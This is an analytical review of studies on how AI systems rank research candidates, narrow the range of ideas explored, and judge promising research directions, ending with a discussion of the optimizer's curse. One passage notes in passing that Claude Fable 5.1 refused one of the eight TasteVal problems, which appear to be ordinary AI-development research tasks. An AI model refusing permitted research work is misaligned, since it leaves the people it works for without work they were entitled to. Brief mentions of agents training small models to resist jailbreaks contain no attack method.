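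### When does a better ranking lead to more discoveries?

In many fields, AI contributes mainly by ranking candidates for expensive tests, such as molecules that might bind to a protein. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023) call this prioritized search in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*. They assume that a success is worth 1, each test costs *c*, and a predictive model gives each candidate's chance of success if all the earlier ones have failed. The researcher should test candidates in order until one succeeds or the next one's chance is below *c*.

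This example compares an existing ranking with two from better predictive models, assuming a test costs 0.10. All candidates ranked below third have less than a 0.10 chance of success.

| Ranking | Chances of the top three | Tests worth running | Chance of a discovery | Average number of tests | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | 0.20, 0.15, 0.12 | 3 | 0.40 | 2.48 | 0.15 |
| Better, first version | 0.40, 0.20, 0.05 | 2 | 0.52 | 1.60 | 0.36 |
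| Better, second version | 0.35, 0.09, 0.08 | 1 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The first version leads to more discoveries with fewer tests. The second is also more profitable than the existing ranking but leads to fewer discoveries. The researcher stops after one test because the ranking identifies one good candidate and shows that the others aren't worth the cost of testing. Running all three tests would have given a 0.46 chance of success. A better ranking therefore raises the chance of a discovery only if it lowers the chance that every candidate the researcher tests will fail. If society values the discovery more than the researcher does, someone else may need to pay for the extra tests.

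Ranking by probability makes sense here only because all successes are equally valuable. Agrawal and colleagues also consider successes of different value, using a result by the economist Martin Weitzman. Suppose one candidate has a 10% chance of being worth 10 and another has a 50% chance of being worth 2. Both have an expected value of 1, but the researcher should test the less likely one first, because if it succeeds, the researcher doesn't need to test the other. An AI that ranks directions only by their chance of success would put these two in the wrong order.

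Better predictions also help less if testing is slow. A researcher who can't wait for one result before starting the next test has to run several at once and pay for them all. With the existing ranking, the third test would no longer be worth its cost, because it would add only about 0.08 (0.8 × 0.85 × 0.12) to the chance of a discovery. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the gains from AI may not appear without substantial investment in testing. They also suggest that researchers may want to test some less promising candidates in areas with little data, to improve later predictions.

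When Agrawal and colleagues add competition, they assume that rivals' lists don't overlap, because the number of possible candidates is so large. This is reasonable if each rival has its own predictive model, but not if they all consult the same AI. If two laboratories have separate lists as good as the existing one, the chance that at least one makes a discovery is 1 − 0.60² = 0.64. If both switch to the first of the better rankings and share it, the chance falls to 0.52. Dividing the shared list between the laboratories would save time but not raise the chance, because only two candidates on it are worth testing.

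There is some evidence that shared information about what looks promising can narrow a real search. In an experiment reported in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024), people looked for the best of several projects with unknown payoffs. Telling them the value of an attractive project that wasn't the best reduced their earnings and the number of breakthroughs. More of them relied on others to explore, so the group learned less.

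Hoelzemann and colleagues found a similar pattern in research on the genetics of disease. Diseases with early evidence of a promising genetic target were 16 percentage points less likely to yield a breakthrough than diseases where early attempts had failed. To separate the effect of the data from other differences between diseases, they used the fact that some human genes have close counterparts in laboratory mice, which makes those genes cheaper to study. Competition between researchers weakened the effect but didn't remove it. The misleading signal was earlier data, not advice from an AI, but an AI that learns from such data could easily repeat it to everyone who asks.

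## Do AI systems narrow the range of directions explored in practice?

Real AI systems do repeat themselves, as the simulations of shared advice assume. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), expert reviewers rated an AI agent's research ideas as more novel than those of other experts. But of 4,000 ideas that the agent generated, only 200 weren't near-duplicates of others. Each idea could look original to a reviewer who saw it alone, even though the whole batch had little variety. The models are long out of date, so the count is mainly of historical interest, but newer work has found the same contrast.

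### Ideas that start from the same papers

In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) compared AI ideas with human papers on a much larger scale. They gave AI agents sets of five related papers, published between 2020 and 2025, from 155 research areas in 12 fields, and asked for a research question and a method based on each set.

They tried five ways of organizing the agents. The simplest was to ask a model once for an idea. In others, a model criticized and revised its own draft, or several agents discussed a plan or held a tournament between hypotheses. They asked for novelty in all the instructions, and in one set they asked for something "unlike anything seen before". Using five language models, they generated 219,655 usable ideas.

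To compare these with human papers, Tang and Yang had a language model extract the question and method from every text, then turned each extract into an embedding. An embedding is a list of numbers designed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between two embeddings is 0 if they point in the same direction and grows as the texts become less alike.

| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
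|---|---|---|
| Breadth (average distance between two texts in the same area) | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Distance from the center of the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's common topics covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |

The human papers are the starting papers for the breadth measure, and later papers that cite at least one starting paper for the other two measures. The common topics are the 10% of keywords that appear most often in a field's papers the following year.

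AI ideas were less spread out than the human papers in 11 of the 12 fields. In mathematics they were more spread out by 0.008, which isn't statistically significant. The gaps for individual fields average about 0.03, so the narrowing within a typical field may be smaller than the overall gap of 0.045.

Ideas could be far from the starting papers and still be similar to each other. Agents that discussed their plans in the roles of a postdoc and a PhD student moved farthest from those papers, to a distance of 0.382, but produced the narrowest set of ideas, with a breadth of 0.541.

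Tang and Yang report that 90.4% of the AI-generated ideas used a method absent from the five starting papers, but only 10.5% posed a new research question. They don't give the same figures for human papers, which also often apply a new method to an old question, so these results don't show that people pose new questions more often.

### How much of the gap comes from the measurements?

Measures of text similarity might reflect a model's habits of phrasing as well as its ideas. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, tested this using ideas for student products costing less than $50. They had a language model rephrase all the human and AI ideas, and 80% to 90% of the difference in diversity remained. Phrasing therefore probably explains little of the gap in Tang and Yang's study, especially since that study compared extracts in a common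 format.

The choice of human baseline is a bigger problem. An idea that combines five papers will tend to fall between them, so a set of such ideas would be less spread out than the papers themselves, even if the agents had no other tendency to converge. The comparison with later papers also favors people, who could draw on work published after the starting papers, while the agents could search only earlier literature. The models may have seen some later papers in training, which would help the agents, but the agents still covered fewer of the next year's topics.

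Average distance is also a crude measure of variety. If a set contains only two distinct ideas, each making up half the set and a distance of 1 apart, the average distance is about 0.5. The average would also be 0.5 if no idea were repeated and every pair were 0.5 apart.

Four fairly small open models accounted for 99% of the runs, so the results are much weaker evidence about stronger ones. The fifth model, GPT-5.4, accounted for only 2,400 runs, all from 2022 papers. It had the largest gap in breadth, scoring 0.518 against 0.585 for the matching human papers. This is some evidence that small models aren't the cause of the narrowing, but GPT-5.4 is itself several releases old.

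In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) compared research ideas from nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with those in 11,683 published papers in machine learning and natural science. For each paper, they identified four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired it, and gave a model the titles and abstracts of those works to generate an idea from. A language model then sorted the human and AI ideas into seven kinds of motivation, such as a missing explanation or a risk of failure, and seven kinds of method, so the comparison didn't rely on text similarity.

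The models proposed connecting existing work much more often than people did. A need to link separate bodies of work motivated 12.1% of human ideas and 47.1% to 64.2% of the models' ideas. Combining or unifying existing approaches was the main method in 5.1% of human ideas and 22.5% to 38.7% of the models' ideas. Chen, Zhao and Cohan also calculated how evenly people and each model used the seven kinds of motivation, on a scale where 1 means equal use. People scored 0.926, and the models scored between 0.550 and 0.758. Larger models didn't always score higher. For example, the 120-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's open model scored 0.550, and the 20-billion-parameter version scored 0.598.

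This fits Tang and Yang's results, since ideas that connect a few given papers would stay close to them. But the instructions may partly explain why the models favored such ideas. Chen, Zhao and Cohan asked the models to identify gaps across the papers provided, which encourages proposals that combine them. The human authors had no such instruction and weren't limited to a handful of abstracts. The study shows convincingly that models given this task favor one kind of idea, but it doesn't show that they would do the same when used in other ways.

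### Has published science become narrower?

In the 2026 *Nature* version of *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), Hao, Xu and colleagues used a language model to search 41.3 million natural science papers from 1980 to 2025 and identified 310,957 that used AI. Most of this period came before ChatGPT, so "AI" here mainly means older machine-learning methods, such as programs that classify images. The researchers describe their results for the newest systems as preliminary.

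Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. Some of this could be because productive scientists adopt new tools sooner. Hao and colleagues still found the advantage in papers and citations when they compared scientists with similar early careers, which weakens that explanation but doesn't rule it out.

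To measure the range of research the papers covered, Hao and colleagues drew random samples of 1,000 papers and calculated the distance from each sample's center to its farthest paper. The median distance was 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI. They examined over 200 subfields and found the same pattern in more than 70% of them.

Their measurement compares AI papers with other papers, not science before and after AI, so it doesn't support their description of AI as shrinking the range of topics that science studies. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, and adding a group of papers on similar topics to a large, varied one can't reduce the range of the whole. Science would narrow only if AI projects drew people away from other topics, which the comparison doesn't measure. Papers that share any other tool, such as an electron microscope, might well cluster by topic too.

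The cause of the clustering is also unclear. Hao and colleagues found that scientists used AI more on topics with plentiful data, while a topic's popularity and funding seemed to make almost no difference. The availability of data may therefore determine where scientists can use AI, which then makes those topics more attractive. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect. But if AI causes even part of the individual advantage, scientists have a reason to move toward data-rich topics regardless of the effect on their field. Similarly, firms in the hiring model adopt a shared algorithm even though it leaves them collectively worse off.

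Hao and colleagues also looked at how often papers that cite the same earlier work cite each other. If ten papers cite the same work, there are 45 possible links between them. The share of possible links that existed was 22% lower when the earlier work used AI. This might mean that researchers crowd around a popular result without building on one another's work. But the papers citing an AI paper covered 3.46% more ground on average than those citing other papers, so individual AI papers don't seem to lead to narrower work.

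*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports that research using AI tends to be more novel, both in what it studies and in how it combines existing knowledge, and to receive more citations, though this depends on how researchers use AI. This evidence is also correlational. It doesn't contradict Hao and colleagues, because papers can each be novel and still cluster around the same topics, as the ideas in the 2024 study did.

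### What AI agents choose to read

The range of directions can narrow before anyone proposes an idea, when researchers decide what to read. In *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, Chupilkin (2026) gave 1,000 copies of GPT-5.6 Sol the titles and abstracts of all 114 regular research articles that the *American Economic Review* published in 2025. Each copy chose which articles it would read in full, with no limit on the number. The copies chose one after another in ten separate communities of 100. Copies in five of the communities saw how many earlier members had chosen each article, while copies in the other five saw nothing about earlier choices.

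The 500 copies that chose independently picked 90 of the 114 papers at least once, while those that saw earlier choices picked 73. Within a single community, the average number of different papers picked fell from about 75 to 53 when copies saw earlier choices. The independent copies all passed over the same 24 papers, which suggests that copies of one model tend to overlook the same things.

Copies that saw earlier choices also picked fewer papers each, 14.3 on average instead of 17.3, which could explain part of the drop in coverage. To test whether this also explained the greater concentration on a few favorites, Chupilkin randomly discarded selections until every community had the same number. The difference in concentration remained. Seeing earlier choices hardly changed the overall ranking of papers, so the copies were mostly concentrating on papers they already favored. About 13 papers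 accounted for 80% of a community's selections when copies could see earlier choices, compared with about 23 when they chose independently.

A second experiment showed that popularity could also direct attention arbitrarily. Chupilkin took 20 papers of middling appeal and created ten pairs of new communities, with ten copies in each community. A random half of the papers started with five invented selections in one community of each pair, and the other half did in the other community. Copies chose these papers 60% of the time with this head start and 14.45% of the time without it, a difference of 45.55 percentage points (95% confidence interval 41.20 to 49.90). The difference was slightly larger among the last five copies in each community than among the first five, so the effect wasn't fading by the end of these short runs.

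This is strong evidence that showing popularity counts changes what this model picks. It doesn't show that AI follows the crowd more than people do, because Chupilkin had no human group, and people also followed one another's choices in the music experiment on which the design was based. The copies of the model also ran at a low reasoning setting and didn't have to spend time reading what they chose. Other models, or the same model with more reasoning, might behave differently. A laboratory that wants its agents to explore can easily remove such counts from a shared reading list and has little reason to keep them.

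### Teams that start apart and end together

In these studies of ideas and reading, the agents never found out whether their choices worked. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) studied teams of agents that did get this feedback. Each team's five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, trained small language models to behave more safely. The agents could read a shared survey of earlier research, and they posted every result and its code to a forum and leaderboard that all five could see.

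In one experiment, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether human ideas would make the teams explore more widely. The teams had to make a small model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety training. There were three kinds of team, with seven runs of each. In the first, the agents received no human idea. In the second, all five agents started from the same idea by an experienced researcher. In the third, each agent started from a different human idea. Agents that received an idea had to implement it faithfully first, but could then change or abandon it for something better.

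Chen, Wen and Kirchner used a language model to sort the teams' proposed methods into eight families, then measured diversity in bits over a moving window of eleven methods. The score is 0 if all eleven belong to one family and 3 if all eight families are used equally. Teams with five different ideas started at 1.9 bits, and those with one shared idea at 1.5. The advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, roughly the score for ten methods from one family and one from another.

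The teams without human ideas finished with the highest average score, but the three averages stayed within one another's 95% intervals throughout, so the experiment doesn't show that human ideas lowered scores. It also can't rule out a modest benefit, since there were only seven runs of each kind on one problem.

Anthropic's weak-to-strong project seems to conflict with this result, since the team with different starting points made much more progress. But the problems differed, and the earlier result compared only two teams. The shared survey may also explain some of the difference, because it gave every jailbreak team a broad set of published methods to start from. A vague suggestion might help a team that would otherwise start with its own first idea, but add little for a team that has already read the literature.

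Agents may have good reason to converge when they can see what works. On jailbreaks, agents moved from training on example answers to training on pairs of better and worse answers once the pairs performed better. Across the ten safety problems in the wider study, teams that explored more broadly didn't get higher scores. Sharing results may even have helped. On one problem, a team with the forum closed 23.3% of the gap to a perfect score, while a team without it closed 17.1%, though each figure comes from a single run.

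But agreement can also come from the literature. On sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user's mistaken belief, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on one well-known approach. If nobody seriously tries a neglected family of methods, the leaderboard can't show whether it would have done better. The experiment therefore shows that different starting ideas don't keep a team diverse for long under these conditions, but it doesn't show whether the teams settled too soon.

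### Can prompts and mixed models widen the search?

If the narrowing comes from how people currently use AI, changing the instructions they give it should reduce the narrowing. Terwiesch and colleagues tested several such changes on their product ideas. They scored diversity as 1 minus the average text similarity between ideas, so higher scores mean more variety.

| Source of 100 ideas | Diversity |
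|---|---|
| GPT-4o, a separate session for each idea | 0.452 |
| AI ideas made "bolder" twice | 0.575 |
| GPT-4o, plain request | 0.679 |
| GPT-4o with random design constraints | 0.735 |
| GPT-4o solving problems that people had identified | 0.739 |
| GPT-4o with random personas | 0.757 |
| Models from four companies, pooled | 0.763 |
| People | 0.773 |

The difference between people and the pooled models wasn't statistically significant. The separate sessions gave the least variety, and they most closely match many researchers each asking the same AI the same question. A model writing a long list has its earlier suggestions in context, while separate sessions can all return the same idea. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that independent AI sessions produce less varied ideas than independent people. It attributes this to two mechanisms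 and suggests that remedies aimed at different ones may work well together.

Asking for bolder ideas backfired because the model kept adding the same features, particularly scents. This may help explain why the requests for novelty in Tang and Yang's study weren't enough. Telling every copy to be original can push them all in the same direction, whereas personas and constraints give each one a different starting point. Random words can help too, according to *Addressing LLM Diversity by Infusing Random Concepts* (2026), although the paper leaves open whether the results are novel. However, when Terwiesch and colleagues used more eccentric personas, including Martians, the ideas differed more from human ones but still clustered together.

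Mixing models added less variety to the research ideas in Tang and Yang's study than to product ideas. Research ideas from two different models in the same area were 0.570 apart on average, so mixing would close only about a third of the gap between the 0.554 without mixing and the 0.599 for humans. One possible reason is that all the research models started from the same papers, while the product models had only a short brief.

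Newer models may not solve the problem by themselves. Most of the later models that Terwiesch and colleagues tested gave more varied ideas than GPT-4 did in March 2023. But o3-mini, released in January 2025, scored only 0.495 because so many of its ideas were desk organizers. These models are now old, so we can't infer from these results how varied current models' ideas are.

Changing the search procedure can also help. *Nova* (2024), an early response to the finding about duplicates, had a model repeatedly plan what to look for next, and reported 3.4 times as many unique novel ideas as without planning. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tried a filter that let agents test a method only if another model judged it surprising enough. On a 100-point scale, the filter raised the novelty of the winning method from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, well above the scores of the human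 ideas. The new winners matched or beat the old ones on the scores the agents were trying to raise. In a separate test of behavior, the new winner was much safer on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

Another option is to generate far more ideas. When Terwiesch and colleagues increased the number of AI ideas from 100 to 1,000, the average distance from a human idea to the nearest AI idea fell from 0.546 to 0.478, and was still falling. The most isolated human idea remained 0.711 away, so some ideas were hard for the AI to reach even when it generated many. Human ideas far from any AI idea tended to interest potential buyers less. But people and the AI produced the same number of ideas that scored above the median on both buyer interest and novelty.

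## How well do AI systems pick the more promising direction?

A longer list of ideas helps a team only if someone can tell which ones are worth pursuing. It is hard to test whether an AI can do this, because a laboratory rarely learns what would have happened in the directions it didn't fund. Researchers have instead compared AI judgments with three things: what experts prefer, what a field goes on to publish, and the results of running the experiments. AI models do poorly when judged against the first two, but they beat experts on some kinds of problem when judged against experimental results.

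### Agreeing with experts

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) tested whether AI models prefer the same research proposals as people who work on AI safety. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed a test for. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four people scored each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing it with a partner.

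When two researchers working alone compared the same pair of proposals, they preferred the same one 53% of the time, about as often as chance would predict. Agreement rose to 68% for judgments made after discussion and with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues built their test from judgments of this kind, keeping only the 92 pairs in which the researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart. The scores of researchers who hadn't taken part in the same discussion agreed with these judgments 77% of the time, which is the estimate of human performance.

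The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched 55 of the expert's 92 choices (60%). Baig and colleagues couldn't distinguish any of the others from guessing, and even Fable 5's lead could be luck. If all 19 models guessed independently, at least one would do that well about half the time. But Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% as it reasoned for longer, and it rose by the same amount when the model scored proposals one at a time. This suggests some real skill, although both tests used the same pairs. Newer models in the test, such as Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, did worse than Fable 5.

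Fable 5 did much worse when both proposals in a pair answered the same question. According to the post announcing *TASTE*, it was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score of 60% implies that it was right on only about four of the other 18. The models gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question, although their instructions told them not to. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy on these 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. A laboratory could easily do the same, so part of the gap between models and experts may be simple to close, though 18 pairs are too few to show how much.

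The models' judgments were also unstable. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the probability that a model gave to one of them by up to 25 percentage points. Examples of the researchers' preferences helped some models but not others. The models often used these examples to work out which techniques a particular researcher liked, which doesn't help them judge a proposal about something new.

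The test may understate how well models would do in practice. Opus 4.6 had already filtered the proposals several times before any person saw them, which had probably removed most of the weaknesses that such a model can detect. A model might do better at sorting unfiltered proposals. A commenter on the post also noted that the researchers had discussed the proposals with one another and the models hadn't. The reply was that a fairer conclusion might indeed be that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion.

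The human standard is also less solid than readers might assume from the 77% figure. The researchers spent about six minutes reading each proposal and four minutes discussing it, and the 92 pairs include only those on which somebody had a clear preference. Baig and colleagues used transcripts of the discussions to trace 23% of disagreements to different expectations about what would work, 21% to different views of how much importance, feasibility and novelty should count, and 17% to someone misreading the proposal. Anthropic explains in its summary of the work that human judgment has to serve as the standard for the research that is hardest to check. That is reasonable, but it means the test measures agreement with a small group of people and can't show whether either side would have chosen the more productive project.

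*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests the narrower skill of recognizing an unworkable method before anyone spends money on it. It uses 1,099 proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, and labeled with reviewers' soundness scores. Kanke describes the models in this study as strongly biased toward approval. A model that approves nearly everything gives a team little help in choosing between research directions.

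### Anticipating what a field does next

A field's later papers show which directions its researchers chose, and using them as evidence doesn't require recruiting experts. An early attempt to use them, *TastyBench* (2025), ranked papers by how quickly they gathered citations and tested whether models could predict the ranking. But citations partly measure fashion, and a paper can gather them quickly because many researchers were already working on its topic.

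In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared whole populations of ideas instead. They collected the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025 and had AI agents use it to write more than 90,000 research proposals. They then checked how closely the proposals resembled the papers people published in those areas between January and August 2026.

To compare ideas, a language model divided each paper and proposal into five parts: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. A human paper gets credit for each part that some similar AI proposal shares, and rare agreements count for more. If a fraction *p* of human papers share a part with another human paper, that part has weight −log₂ *p*. For example, agreement on the type of contribution counts for 1 if half of human papers share their type with a similar human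 paper, and agreement on the research plan counts for 4 if only one in sixteen shares its plan.

By this measure, the AI proposals reached 18% of the human level, which is itself low. When Zhong and colleagues compared the 2026 papers with one another, they found matches for only 11% to 14% of the weighted parts, so the AI proposals matched roughly 2%. The agents did somewhat better at choosing what to read, reaching 26% of the human level for overlap in cited papers. They often took up the same problems and motivations as people, but seldom the same concrete approaches and plans. Producing up to 17 times as many proposals didn't close the gap.

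Some of this gap has little to do with judgment. Two people writing in 2026 could both respond to something that happened that spring, while the agents had only the literature up to 2025. A published paper also describes an approach that its authors had tried and kept, whereas nobody had tried the proposals. The scores also don't follow the models' general ability. Llama 4 Scout, released in April 2025, matched 4.3% of the weighted parts in machine learning systems when it chose its own topics, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, released in July 2026, matched 1.4%. That threefold difference probably doesn't reflect better research taste in the older model. At least four of the six models were also the smaller, cheaper members of their families, so the study provides little evidence about the strongest systems.

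A proposal that matches no human paper might be original, so Zhong and colleagues had experts compare AI proposals with human papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success, and those that matched no human paper did worst. This is the most informative result in the study because it doesn't depend on how closely the proposals resemble human papers. However, the experts were judging unfinished work, and they may be too harsh on unfamiliar ideas.

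*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI models with a leading political scientist's published work. The newest models designed better studies than the published ones but mostly failed to pick better questions. This seems to be the opposite of the weakness in IdeaTaste, where the models found the community's questions more easily than its methods.

The two results are compatible, because finding a question that many people in a field are working on is much easier than finding a better question than the one a leading scholar chose. A problem also usually has several good research plans, so a model could design a sound study that doesn't match any researcher's plan. That can't explain why the experts in IdeaTaste expected the AI proposals to fail more often, but political science and machine learning may differ in this respect.

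### Running the experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently people and models choose experiments when they can see the results. The person or model being tested describes an experiment in words, and a separate AI agent writes the code, runs it and reports back. The person or model then decides what to try next. The agent is the same for everyone and doesn't know whether a person or a model is instructing it. The eight test problems come from AI development and include selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing on one processor.

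Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and paid them to read about the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before they started. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the human baseline. If the expert who set the baseline needed all 40 hours to reach a score and a model reaches it in 20, the model is twice as efficient.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the expert baseline (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). At that rate, the model would need about 17 hours for work that took the expert 40, with a range of 9 to 35 hours. An attempt by the model cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. Claude Fable 5.1 was 1.68 times as efficient as the baseline on the seven problems it did not refuse, but its interval was 0.76 to 3.81, so it may have been no better than the experts.

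The comparison is fairly generous to people, since it takes the best human attempt on each problem but averages six attempts by each model. The models' advantage is mainly in speed. The leading models have become much quicker at reaching a good solution, with their efficiency doubling about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the experts' have grown more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration.

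Agents also did well in other projects with a fixed problem and a measurable score. In the study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to develop methods for making small models safer, and the agents' best methods beat theirs. The agents in Anthropic's weak-to-strong project beat the human researchers by a wide margin. Both results depend on the whole research process, including how many attempts each side could make, so they are weaker evidence about judgment than TasteVal, where people and models had the same computing budget and the same programmer.

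Kanke's agents, by contrast, chose their own questions and ranked their five experiments before seeing any results, knowing that all five would run. Three AI models then audited the finished work and rated its research value. The rankings are therefore judged against models' opinions of real results, which is a better standard than opinions of a plan but a weaker one than a measured outcome.

After the auditors' review and two further checks on novelty, 194 of the 415 experiments counted as sound, valuable and new. Reviewers, who were also AI models, judged 73 of these original, meaning that they went beyond the paper and that few researchers would have thought of them. The figures below are for agents working alone. Each model proposed 35 experiments, except Claude Opus 5.5, which proposed 30.

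| Model | Sound, valuable and new (average out of 5) | Original experiments | Sound experiments that passed the agent's own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.57 | 21 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.43 | 3 | 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.33 | 2 | 53% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.00 | 20 | 27% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.71 | 6 | 33% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 0.14 | 5 | 39% |

The four larger models could clearly propose worthwhile experiments, but they were less good at picking the best of their own. The agents' top choices matched the auditors' favorite more often than random picks would, which is one time in five. But Kanke couldn't show that these choices were better than the experiment the agent had written down first, or better than the top choice of a fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the five plans.

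One possible explanation is that a model tends to write its favorite idea first, so ranking the ideas afterward would add little. The study also included only seven papers, so it could easily have missed a small improvement.

The agents' forecasts of which experiments would pass their thresholds show a similar pattern. They were more accurate than assigning every experiment the same base rate, but not measurably more accurate than the forecasts of the fresh copy, which hadn't read the code or searched the literature as the agents had.

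Passing a threshold is also a poor sign that an experiment was worth running. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol passed their own thresholds about half as often as the two larger Claude models, partly because they usually set a stricter statistical test. In one case, four runs tested the same hypothesis, and the reviewers thought all four results supported it. Three agents had required a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth had required 8 and failed. A laboratory that rewarded agents for passing would favor the Claude models, although the two GPT models proposed far more of the original experiments.

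Organizing four copies of a model into a team raised the cost from $15.30 to $23.90 per run without clearly improving the proposals overall. Two copies proposed experiments, a third criticized them, and a fourth made the final selection. Different copies and different models also tended to make similar proposals. One paper's appendix argued that a faster way of generating text was correct, and all eight runs by the larger models began with the same check of that argument.

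Running experiments can also overturn experts' judgments. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Yang and Hashimoto had people carry out ideas from their 2024 study. The advantage that expert reviewers had given the AI ideas then disappeared, as Kanke notes, so the finding is as much about the reviewers as about the models.

### Why models win some of these tests and lose others

TasteVal differs from TASTE in at least three ways: it gives the researcher a fixed problem, returns results quickly, and scores the outcome by measurement instead of expert opinion. Any of these differences could explain why models beat experts in one and barely beat guessing in the other.

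Noisy expert opinion can't account for much of the difference between experts and models. Suppose one proposal in each TASTE pair really is better, every expert picks it with the same probability *q*, and experts err independently. Two experts then agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², which equals 0.77 when *q* is about 0.87. Even a perfect judge would therefore match only 87% of the labels, and a model that matches 60% is picking the better proposal about 64% of the time. Correcting for noise raises both scores but widens the gap from 17 points to 23.

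This calculation fails if the experts share a mistaken belief, because they would then agree and all be wrong. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* shows that this could happen. A model could then be marked wrong for a correct choice, and only running the proposals would reveal the error. But Kanke's study suggests that bad human labels aren't the only problem, since its scoring used no human preferences and the agents' rankings still added little. Noise explains why TASTE can't distinguish one model from another. With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will score anywhere between about 40% and 60%, and the true range is wider because some proposals appear in as many as ten pairs.

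Giving models a fixed problem seems to help them only in some circumstances. Hall and Myers's results fit the idea that models are better at solving a given problem than at choosing one. But in TASTE, Fable 5 did much worse when both proposals addressed the same question than when they addressed different ones, and Zhong and colleagues found that agents arrived at the problems a community works on more readily than at its approaches. If choosing the problem were the main difficulty, we would expect the opposite of both results. A fixed problem may help mainly because it usually comes with a score.

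Fast feedback fits the evidence best. It lets a researcher make up for poor foresight by trying things. Someone who knows nothing about ten variants of a method has a 40% chance of finding the best one if they can test four, but only a 10% chance if they have to commit to one in advance. In TasteVal, the experts could learn from results too, so the models' lead suggests that the models are better at using feedback, at least when it comes quickly. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge deliberately choosing problems that are easy to check and have quick feedback. In TASTE, IdeaTaste and Kanke's study, the models had to judge without any results.

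None of these studies varied the speed of feedback while keeping everything else the same, so this explanation is still untested. Kanke's design would allow a simple test in which some agents see the result of one experiment before ranking the other four, and others rank them without it. If seeing the result improved the agents' rankings much more than a human expert's, the models' strength would lie in learning from evidence.

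The team with 300 agent-hours could ask a model to choose among three written plans, or it could give each plan a short trial first and have the model judge the results. The second approach is much closer to the conditions in which models have done well, but it depends on early results being a good guide to later ones. If the interpretability branch achieves nothing until it has had 80 hours of work, a ten-hour trial will make it look worthless, however well the model interprets the results.

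## Why are attractive branches overrated, and do AI agents leave them in time?

A team that gives several branches a short trial and continues with the winner should expect the winner to do worse later than it did in the trial. A branch can come first because it is good, because it was lucky, or both, so winners have usually had better luck than average. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. It happens even if nobody is biased or careless.

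Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces one of their examples in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. Two options are equally good, and the estimate of each is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount, so each estimate is right on average. But there is a 75% chance that at least one is too high, so someone who picks the option with the higher estimate will overrate it 75% of the time.

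The general proof compares the chosen branch, which has the highest estimate, with the branch that is actually best. The chosen branch's estimate is at least as high as the best branch's, and its true value is no higher, so its estimate minus its true value is at least as large as the same difference for the best branch. If estimates are right on average, that difference averages zero for the best branch, so it must average zero or more for the chosen one.

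### How much luck the winner has had

Suppose *n* branches are equally good, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation *s*. The winner is then overrated by *s* times the average of the largest of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives the integral for this average, which produces these values:

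| Branches compared | Average overrating of the winner |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85*s* |
| 10 | 1.54*s* |
| 30 | 2.04*s* |
| 100 | 2.51*s* |
| 1,000 | 3.24*s* |

For example, suppose every branch would really score 0.50 on the scale from Anthropic's weak-to-strong project, and a short trial has an error of 0.10. The best of ten branches will score about 0.65 in its trial, and the best of 100 about 0.75. If an AI supplies the extra 90 ideas, the winner's trial score rises by about 0.10, but its real score is still 0.50.

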